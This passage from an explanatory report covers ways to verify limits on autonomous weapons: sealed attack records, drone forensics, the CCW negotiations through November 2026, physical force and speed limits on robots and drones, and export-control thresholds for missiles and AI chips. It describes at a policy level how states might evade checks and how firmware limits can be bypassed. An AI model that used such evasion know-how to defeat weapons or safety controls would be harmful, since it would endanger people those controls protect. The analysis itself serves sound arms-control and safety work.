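Suppose the control station's box records an order at 14:03:07 and the weapon's box records a shot at 14:03:09. The order came first, so it could have caused that shot, but it could not have caused a shot at 14:03:05. The station's hash in the weapon's box also shows that the two were in contact at the time. If the army later edits the video to insert an operator, the hash of the edited video will not match the stored one.

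Altmann suggests that the organization choose attacks to examine either at random or in response to suspicion. Grounds for suspicion include reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Even a small random sample is likely to include a forbidden attack if there were many of them. If the organization examines a share f of all recorded attacks, and k of them were forbidden, the chance that the sample includes at least one forbidden attack is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. With a sample of 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 forbidden attacks and 95% for 300. At a million attacks a year, about six full-time inspectors could review the 10,000 sampled records if each took an hour.

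However, the sample would include only attacks that left a record, and an army could keep some drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore require states to register every remotely operated weapon. If the treaty also banned fielding an armed drone that was unregistered or had no glass box, part of the rule on behavior would become a rule on equipment, and investigators could prove a breach from a wreck without reading any software.

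A state could also falsify a record before sealing it. The hash can prove that the video wasn't altered after the attack, but not that it was genuine. Convincing fake video is much easier to make now than in 2013, but the state would have to produce it almost immediately, because the control station sends its hash right after the attack.

Having an operator approve every target the computer proposes would be simpler. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring one deliberate action to select a target when the choice is ambiguous, and another to attack. An operator who performed both without thinking would still leave a record of full compliance. Altmann says researchers have not yet studied cheating systematically.

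Armies already record their remotely controlled attacks, and Altmann calls the extra cost of a glass box negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is more convincing for a large aircraft than for a drone that costs $500 and flies once. If a glass box cost $50, it would add 10% to the price of such a drone, or $50 million for a million of them. A one-way drone also destroys its box, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before the attack. Jamming could cut off that transmission just when an onboard guidance module takes over the steering.

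### Examining captured drones

Kallenborn's approach relies on evidence gathered during a war, so it needs no access to an army's bases or records. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from downed drones and trace their components, as the organization Conflict Armament Research does. Sensors near the battlefield might also detect reactions too fast for a human pilot. Hundreds of drones flying together are weaker evidence of autonomy, since they may be following preprogrammed GPS routes. Autonomy is a more likely explanation if the drones adapt together to unexpected events.

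Investigators collect all this evidence after an attack, and none of it can show that a state has no autonomous weapons. Armies can encrypt a drone's data or have the drone destroy itself. Investigators also lack reference data for military drones, though they often have it for commercial models.

A missing antenna has also become less reliable evidence that a drone had no remote link. Russia and Ukraine now use drones that unwind a thin optical fiber behind them, and a pilot can steer through the fiber without any radio signal to jam. An investigator has to rule out a fiber connection first.

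Even examining an intact drone may not establish whether it chose its own target. A United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defense procurement agency, denied that anyone had used it this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Finding autonomous software on the drone would establish that it could have chosen its target, but investigators would need logs or other records of the attack to determine whether it had done so.

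The recording scheme and drone forensics work best together, because wrecks can reveal the unregistered drones that the records omit. The table compares all five designs.

| Design | What it bans | What inspectors check | Main cost | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the whole class | All armed uncrewed vehicles | Weapons and fittings at bases | Armies lose weapons they rely on | Arm civilian drones when war begins |
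| Inspection of firing parts | AI control of firing | The source of firing commands, and AI chips | Redesigned weapons | Change the code or wiring afterward |
| Fixed circuit | Firing without a signed command | The chip and the trigger's wiring | Faults that need new chips | Copy the key or automate the console |
| Sealed records | Attacks that no person ordered | Hashes, then a sample of full records | Glass boxes and regular inspections | Use unregistered drones or approve every target |
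| Drone forensics | Autonomous attacks | Remote links, chips, code and logs | Specialist laboratories, and delay | Encrypt the data or destroy the drone |

### Guidance modules in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made the hardware for partial autonomy cheap and common. The Kolibri 10 Advance gets its partial autonomy from an add-on module, and the Molniya drones that hit Zaporizhzhia carried small Nvidia computers. In December 2024, Nvidia cut the price of a developer kit for the Jetson Orin Nano, a palm-sized computer that can run image-recognition models, to $249.

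More complete guidance kits cost more. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. The kits let a drone keep following a target when jamming cuts its radio link.

A basic attack drone costs around $500, so a $1,500 autonomous guidance kit quadruples the price, but it may pay for itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit costs about $3,300 without the kit and $2,700 with it. With a $250 module that worked equally well, a hit would cost $1,000. These figures are rough because success depends heavily on jamming and on the target, but they help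 explain why neither army is likely to give up such modules during the war.

A physical limit on the module would also work poorly, because the same hardware can either finish an attack that a person began or choose the target itself, depending on its software. Banning the modules would therefore take away protection against jamming from every army that keeps a person in charge of targets. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because the modules use ordinary commercial computers.

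Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state could not easily hide. In Ukraine, developers can test new software in combat, where a drone attack used as a test looks like any other.

A physical ban on small armed drones is unrealistic while this war continues, and it would be hard to negotiate afterward with countries that had built their defenses around these drones. Limits on larger uncrewed weapons are more plausible, because states have fewer of them and take longer to build or convert them. States could also require every armed drone to have a working remote link and a glass box. The Molniya drones without antennas would have broken such a rule, unless they had another link. Simple drones that fly to preset coordinates would break it too.

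### What the Geneva draft regulates

Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible agreement.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, would have prohibited using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also had more specific provisions for states to follow:

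- **Human control:** People should exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" within a responsible chain of command.
- **Targets:** States should restrict the weapons to military objects.
- **Area, duration and scale:** States should limit where and how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it can make autonomously.
- **Changes by the weapon:** A weapon should not be able to alter its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it operates.
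- **Updates:** States should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

Nearly all of these are rules about behavior, and each state would check its own compliance. The draft included internal investigations and a voluntary exchange of practices for legal reviews, but no international inspections. Its provision on updates would require governments to review new software, but it would not help a rival detect a skipped review.

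Hardware could enforce some of the limits. A drone that flies at 60 kilometers an hour and has a 20-minute battery cannot get more than 20 kilometers from its launch point in still air, whatever its software does. But it could still reach anywhere in an area of more than 1,250 square kilometers, so the battery restricts it less precisely than a defined perimeter would. A one-way drone can make only one attack, but this doesn't limit the total number of attacks, since an army can launch a thousand such drones.

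The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, with a changed definition. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the definition covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, resulting in loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The group's chair considered the meaning unchanged, but EJIL: Talk! disagrees. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The components can differ from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to list them in advance. An inspector who examined only a drone would miss a targeting program on a distant server.

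The word "capable" is also ambiguous. It could cover a remotely controlled drone with an autonomous mode that its owner never turns on. It is unclear whether it also covers a drone that has all the necessary hardware but lacks the software. If it does, the definition would cover many remotely controlled drones now in service. Otherwise, a state could keep its drones outside the definition until it loaded the software.

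According to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the United States and Russia also deleted several safeguards on the last day of the September talks. These required that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that states consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has similar provisions, as Tan notes from the same report in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September.

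Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide only after the drafting whether it should be legally binding. Jurist reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward".

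Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed overnight. Around two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Even the earlier proposal left open whether the instrument would be binding.

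Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one, warning that it could lead toward a global system of governance.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Like most of the governments taking part, they argued that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. Fewer states, 76, had been ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft as it stood before the September deletions, according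 to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block what a majority supports.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) called for banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Inspectors could check the warhead for partial evidence of compliance, since a charge built to pierce armor differs from one built to scatter fragments among people. But crews can change the warhead on many small drones in minutes, and an armor-piercing charge can also kill a person standing in the open.

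Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions did so in 1997 and 2008, and their treaties require members to report on the banned weapons they are destroying. A treaty on autonomous weapons could add registration and sealed records for its own members without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree. But it would give members no right to inspect either country's drones, and members that felt threatened might leave. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

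## Limits on force, speed and energy in robots and drones

A programming mistake can make a machine dangerous even when its owner hides nothing from inspectors. Engineers therefore sometimes build machines that can do only tolerable harm whatever their programs do. Such a limit is physical if it comes from the machine's weight, motors, gears or wiring, but an update can remove a limit set in firmware.

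### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It aimed a beam of electrons at tumors near the skin. For deeper tumors, it used a much stronger beam and put a metal target in its path to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

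An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam, and mechanical interlocks to physically prevent the machine from operating in an unsafe state. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL chose not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, patients received massive overdoses that caused deaths and serious injuries.

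AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety, but more overdoses followed. In Tyler, Texas, an operator could trigger one by correcting a treatment entry within a few seconds. Thousands of hours of earlier use had not revealed this programming error.

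The Therac-20 is the best evidence for interlocks. Leveson and Turner report that its software contained the same error that led to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but its hardware limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. Engineers found the error in the Therac-20 only after the Therac-25 accidents.

The FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safety and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software features would prevent catastrophic results. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the software alone, because AECL also investigated poorly and responded slowly. They advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. However,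 Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An inspector who finds an interlock therefore also needs to check whether software controls it.

### A speed limit for robots beside people

Traditional factory robots work behind fences. Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a space with people and may touch them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published force limits for such contact in ISO/TS 15066. ISO carried the limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The limits draw on a University of Mainz study that measured how much pressure it took to cause pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults.

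Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the body's soft tissue. The highest permitted speed at contact is:

v = F ÷ √(μk), where μ = (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the spring, and μ is the reduced mass. When the tissue is most compressed, the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, and the tissue has absorbed ½μv² of energy. A spring pushing back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the formula.

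For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 newtons (N), a stiffness of 25 N per millimeter and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The force limit doubles to 280 N for contact lasting less than half a second. For the robot, ISO counts half the weight of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load counts as 15 kilograms. The calculation is then:

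μ = (15 × 40) ÷ (15 + 40) = 10.9 kg

v = 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s

This is less than half of normal walking speed. A lighter robot may move faster. At an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the limit would be 1.06 meters per second. Padding also raises the limit. In one case in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), allowing for a soft cover doubled the calculated limit from 0.16 to 0.32 meters per second.

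The robot's mass and padding are physical, but its controller usually enforces the speed limit. Manufacturers typically protect the safety settings with a password so that an ordinary task program cannot change them, whether a person or an AI model wrote it, but someone with the password still can. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 standard added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

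### What the contact model leaves out

The formula leaves out the shape of the object that hits the person. Zanella and colleagues point out that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and that the standard force values usually assume an area of no more than about one square centimeter. A screwdriver tip with a tenth of that contact area would have to move at a tenth of the speed. A cobot with rounded edges can therefore become unsafe when someone puts a sharp tool in its gripper, even if its motors and software stay the same.

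The formula also assumes that the body can recoil. If a worker's chest is against a wall, only the robot's 15 kilograms count as the moving mass, and the lower limit of 140 N applies because the pressure may be sustained. The permitted speed falls to 0.23 meters per second. The standard's method uses this lower limit but still assumes that the chest can move, which gives 0.27 meters per second. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the standard may underestimate the risk to trapped people, especially to their necks, hands and arms.

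The formula uses the robot's speed relative to the person. Someone who walks into a stationary robot at 1.4 meters per second exceeds the limit for the chest, and no restriction on the robot's motors could prevent that.

### A class of robots defined by their hardware

The 2025 standard also introduced a limit that is much closer to purely physical. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a category called Class I. The moving parts of a Class I robot weigh at most 10 kilograms, and the robot can move no faster than 0.25 meters per second and push with no more than 50 N. The manufacturer has to meet these figures without counting any safety functions, so a powerful robot slowed down by its software does not qualify.

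Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 N is below the pain threshold at every place the Mainz study tested. Even if all 10 kilograms moved at full speed, the arm would have only 0.31 joules (J) of kinetic energy, while the chest example allows about 1.6 J to enter the body. Because the hardware is so weak, the standard allows Class I robots to have less reliable safety functions, including a single unmonitored control circuit.

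The classification covers only the arm. The company that installs the robot must assess the attached tool separately, because 50 N on a blade's edge can cut deeply. Class I also excludes much useful work, since 50 N is only about the weight of a 5-kilogram object. Most mobile robots exceed the weight limit because their base counts as moving mass.

### The cost of slow robots

Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, to estimate how much speed manufacturers give up for safety. With good information about how a collision would happen, the arm could on average safely hit a person's hand at 2.2 meters per second and their chest at 1.5, but their face at only 0.22. Without information about which body part it might hit or whether the person might be trapped, it would have to stay at about 0.10 meters per second at all times, so moving one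 meter would take ten seconds instead of less than one.

Many factories accept such a loss because simple systems are cheaper and more reliable. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most force-limiting methods slow a robot even when the nearest person is far away. A robot can instead move quickly until a sensor detects someone approaching. This recovers much of the lost time, but safety then depends on the sensor and the software that interprets its readings.

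A fence physically protects people and lets the robot run at full speed, but people can no longer work beside it. Zanella and colleagues cite research in which teams of people and robots finished work in as little as half the time people needed alone. A fence may not make a robot that only stacks boxes any less useful, but it would remove the reason for buying one that hands parts to an assembler.

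### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, sets no general limit on a machine's force or speed. It requires manufacturers to first remove or reduce hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. This order favors physical limits, but manufacturers may still use software for safety functions.

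An independent body must assess a safety function before sale if the function uses machine learning and can change its own behavior. A machine whose control system learns must stay within its defined task and space of movement. A manufacturer could enforce that space with a mechanical stop that blocks a robot's arm, or with a boundary stored in firmware. An inspector can test a mechanical stop by pushing the arm against it, but an update could move the firmware boundary after a test.

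### Humanoid robots

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a robot standing on two legs needs power to balance and may fall over without it. If a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its center of mass drops 0.8 meters, gravity releases about 470 J. Only part of that energy would go into a person in its way, but the total is about 300 times the contact formula's limit for the chest. Limiting joint speed would not reduce this energy, because it comes from the robot's weight and height.

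A smaller robot releases less energy when it falls. A 20-kilogram robot whose center of mass drops 0.4 meters releases about 78 J, one-sixth as much as the larger robot, but it could not lift heavy boxes or reach high shelves. A broad wheeled base makes falls less likely but prevents the robot from climbing stairs. Early commercial users of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, kept people out of the area where it worked.

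Standards for humanoids and other robots that need active control to stay upright are at an early stage. In 2025 an ISO group began drafting ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots of this kind. That year, a study group at the engineering association IEEE recommended work on how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and make their interaction with people safe. ISO 10218 (*Robotics*, 2025) would not cover a humanoid in a home, because it excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, covers some of these machines.

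### Drone weight and energy classes

Drones can also injure people by falling. If the motors fail, a speed limit in the firmware can't slow the fall, and the drone's weight, shape and materials determine how badly it injures someone below. Regulators in the United States and the EU therefore use weight or impact energy as the main limit for flights near people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the American categories in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021). Category 2 drones must cause less injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 J) of energy to a person. For Category 3, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 J), but pilots may not fly these drones over open-air gatherings. A fourth category covers drones with an airworthiness certificate. The European Union (2025) sorts drones into classes labeled C0 to C4, mostly by weight, including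 any load.

| Class | Physical limit | Limit usually set in firmware |
|---|---|---|
| US Category 1 | 0.55 pounds (250 g); no exposed blades that would cut skin | None |
| US Category 2 | Less injury than from 15 J; no exposed blades that would cut skin | Top speed, if the injury test relied on it |
| US Category 3 | Less injury than from 34 J; no exposed blades that would cut skin | Top speed, if the injury test relied on it |
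| EU C0 | Under 250 g | 19 m/s in level flight; height of 120 m |
| EU C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J to a person's head | 19 m/s in level flight; height of 120 m or one the pilot selects |
| EU C2 | Under 4 kg | Slow mode of 3 m/s, except on fixed-wing drones; height as for C1 |
| EU C3 | Under 25 kg and under 3 m across | Height as for C1 |
| EU C4 | Under 25 kg | No automatic flight beyond help with stability or a lost radio link |

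An inspector can check a drone's weight with a kitchen scale, but weight is only a rough proxy for injury. A 900-gram drone flying at 19 meters per second has 162 J of kinetic energy, twice the alternative limit for its class. In a collision, it would usually transfer less than 162 J to a person, because drones bend, break and glance off. The American injury limits take this into account, but checking a drone against them requires impact tests. Virginia Tech helped develop a method for these tests that uses dummies.

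The EU's figure of 80 J is about 50 times the energy that the robot formula allows into a person's chest. According to *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017), 80 J was an old rule of thumb based on estimates of how deadly shrapnel is, and an American task force associated it with a 30% chance of death from a blow to the head. The robot limits are meant to prevent pain. The gap is partly reasonable, because a cobot may touch the same worker every day while few people are ever hit by a drone, but a drone just under the EU limit could still kill someone.

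Some limits that look physical depend partly on software. Section 107.150 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Variable mode and variable configuration of small unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), lets one drone qualify for several categories if the pilot cannot inadvertently switch between its modes. If injury depended only on kinetic energy, a drone that met the Category 2 limit at 10 meters per second could meet the Category 3 limit at 15. This condition does not prevent a pilot from deliberately selecting the fast mode above a crowd. The FAA also allows firmware updates that follow the drone's operating instructions.

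The ban on automatic flight in class C4 is listed with product requirements such as weight, but it restricts software. The class suits traditional model aircraft, which pilots steer by hand. Manufacturers may declare on their own responsibility that a C4 drone complies. If the drone's circuit board can run an autopilot, the owner might be able to break the rule just by installing new firmware.

Weight limits also restrict what drones can do. A drone under 250 grams can film a roof but cannot carry a useful amount of medicine or a heavy thermal camera. During the FAA's consultation, several commenters worried that adding or changing a camera could disqualify a drone from flying over people. The FAA responded by letting manufacturers specify which loads and modifications still meet the injury limit. Weight does not account for every harm, since a very light drone can film someone through a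 bedroom window. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) therefore calls for operators to register if their drones can transfer more than 80 J to a person or if the flights threaten privacy or security.

### No-fly zones that disappeared

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small drones, began programming its products in 2013 not to fly near airports. With this method, called geofencing, the drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not enter marked areas. But Fortune (2015) reported that users with a reason to fly in a restricted area, such as an airline inspecting its own planes, could unlock their drones by registering a phone number and credit card.

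On January 13, 2025, DJI turned its American no-fly zones into warning zones, a year after making a similar change in Europe (DJI, 2025). AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* describes how a software update made the change. The drones' motors, batteries and weight stayed the same. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that DJI had introduced the restriction voluntarily, since the FAA requires only that operators receive a warning. The EU rules for classes C1 to C3 likewise require a drone to warn its pilot of a possible airspace violation, but not to stop.

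Removing the geofence spared lawful operators from having to unlock their drones for work the authorities had already approved, but it also took away a barrier to careless pilots. No light physical component could replace the geofence, because a drone that can fly one kilometer over a field can also fly that far toward a runway.

### Laws against armed robots

Some laws and proposed laws ban weapons on robots and drones without banning the machines themselves. Since 2018, US federal law has prohibited flying a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission, with a fine of up to $25,000. The law applies whether a pilot or a program steers the drone. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to ban the manufacture, sale and use of robots and drones with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the armed forces, their contractors and police bomb disposal. Boston Dynamics,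 which makes the four-legged robot Spot, supported the bill.

Such rules take away very little of robots' usefulness to farmers, builders and factories, far less than limits on speed or weight would. They are also easier to check than a rule about who decides to fire. But ISO 10218 excludes robots for law enforcement and military use, and the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, so separate laws have to cover both.

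Police have armed a robot that was not designed as a weapon. In July 2016, officers in Dallas killed a gunman by attaching about a pound of explosive to the arm of a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot and detonating it near him. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after public protests.

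A ban on mounted weapons is harder to apply to a humanoid robot with working hands, because the robot can hold a weapon without a mount. It could pick up a kitchen knife or a pistol in seconds, and an inspector who examined it beforehand would see only the hands it uses for chores such as loading a dishwasher. Limiting its strength would not solve the problem either, because pulling the trigger of a typical pistol takes about 25 N, half the force that a Class I robot may exert.

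## Performance thresholds in export controls

Many products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Exporters often cannot tell what a foreign buyer will do with them, and customs officers know even less. Governments therefore list such products by technical figures, such as range or computing performance, that a manufacturer can measure and print on a data sheet. An exporter whose product exceeds the figure needs a license to send it to certain countries. Other rules cover weaker products when the exporter knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use, but such knowledge is hard to prove.

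### The missile regime and its two numbers

In 1987, Japan and six Western countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. It is a political understanding, not a treaty, and each government issues its own licenses. The strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. Members have agreed to presume strongly against exporting them.

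The 500 kilograms was the assumed weight of a simple, early nuclear warhead. The 300 kilometers was roughly the range a missile would need in the smallest region where a country might use one. Chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less, so members later extended Category II, which they license case by case, to systems with a range of 300 kilometers, whatever their payload.

A manufacturer cannot keep a missile out of Category I by selling it with a light warhead, because the regime accounts for the owner's ability to carry a heavier warhead by loading less fuel. Suppose a cruise missile can hold 700 kilograms of warhead and fuel together and burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometer. With a 300-kilogram warhead, it can fly 800 kilometers. With a 500-kilogram warhead, it has room for 200 kilograms of fuel and can still fly 400 kilometers, so it belongs in Category I. The official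 range also excludes limits imposed by radio links or operating restrictions, so a software setting cannot lower it.

Manufacturers have instead designed products to fall just short of the figures. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometers and a payload of 480 kilograms. The Indian-Russian BrahMos missile had a stated range of 290 kilometers until India joined the regime in June 2016. Nine months later, India tested one at about 450 kilometers, which suggests the earlier figure reflected export rules more than engineering limits.

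The regime covered drones as well as cruise missiles from the start. As drones got larger, more of them reached Category I. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly more than 1,800 kilometers. Its smaller predecessor, the Predator, carried about 200 kilograms and stayed in Category II. The United States turned down many requests for large armed drones, but China, which is not a member of the regime, sold its own to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others.

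The United States proposed relaxing the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules for slow drones, but the regime's members decide by consensus and did not agree. In July 2020, the Trump administration began on its own to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometers an hour. This limit covered the Reaper, which flies at about 480, but excluded the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies at about 880. In September 2025, the State Department also said it would review exports of large drones as it reviews fighter aircraft, although the Reaper's range and payload had not changed. Supporters argued that the old interpretation let China gain sales and influence. Senator Bob Menendez warned in 2020 that the change made it more likely that drones would be sold to governments that abuse human rights.

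Speed is also a poor way to separate drones from missiles. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in large numbers, flies at less than 200 kilometers an hour. It can travel well over 1,000 kilometers, but its warhead of roughly 50 kilograms is far too light for Category I.

### Intrusion software, which has no data sheet

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They were responding to companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, which sold spying programs to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents.

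The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, alters data, or changes a program's normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

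Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. An explanation of how the exploit works could count as controlled technology. A company with engineers in several countries might therefore need a license before those engineers could discuss a flaw in its own product, while criminals would keep using the flaw without a license. Google told the US government in 2015 that a draft American rule could require it to seek thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The same year, HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

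The US government dropped its draft, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. American controls with further exceptions took effect in March 2022. The controls had some use before these changes, since Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export license in 2016 and required the company to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. But the exemptions depend on why someone is sharing the code. The same exploit can serve an attacker and the engineer who repairs the flaw, whereas a missile that can carry a heavier warhead is physically different from one that cannot.

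### A performance score for AI chips

An AI chip's data sheet lists its performance, which export controls can use to set a threshold. Governments had restricted exports of fast computers for decades, but ordinary products kept exceeding the thresholds. In 1999, Apple advertised that its Power Mac G4 desktop computer was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under American export rules. The United States later adopted a measure that counted only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which suited weapons simulations. AI models mostly use shorter numbers, often 16 or 8 bits, so an AI chip could be much more powerful than its score indicated.

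On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, introduced a new score. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting speed in a different number format.

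The 2022 rule restricted exports to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes (GB) a second. Links matter because developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The A100 met both thresholds, with links that carried exactly 600 GB a second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the rule aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. But a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the same whether it is used to design missiles or recommend videos. BIS rejected calls to give companies six months' notice because Chinese buyers could have used that time to stockpile equipment.

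### Redesigned chips and revised rules

Within about a month, Nvidia had a version of the A100 for China, called the A800. It had the same TPP, but Nvidia had cut its link speed to 400 GB a second, so it met only one of the two conditions. Nvidia said customers could not program the chip to exceed this limit. This promise mattered because the processor was as powerful as the A100's. In 2021, Nvidia had accidentally removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its graphics cards by publishing a test version of the card's software. The company also made the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100 with slower links.

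The slower links were inconvenient but did not prevent advanced work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers assigned 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to managing communication, which left about 15% fewer for calculation.

In October 2023, BIS removed the condition on links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that a chip would now need a license if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new one for *performance density*:

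performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

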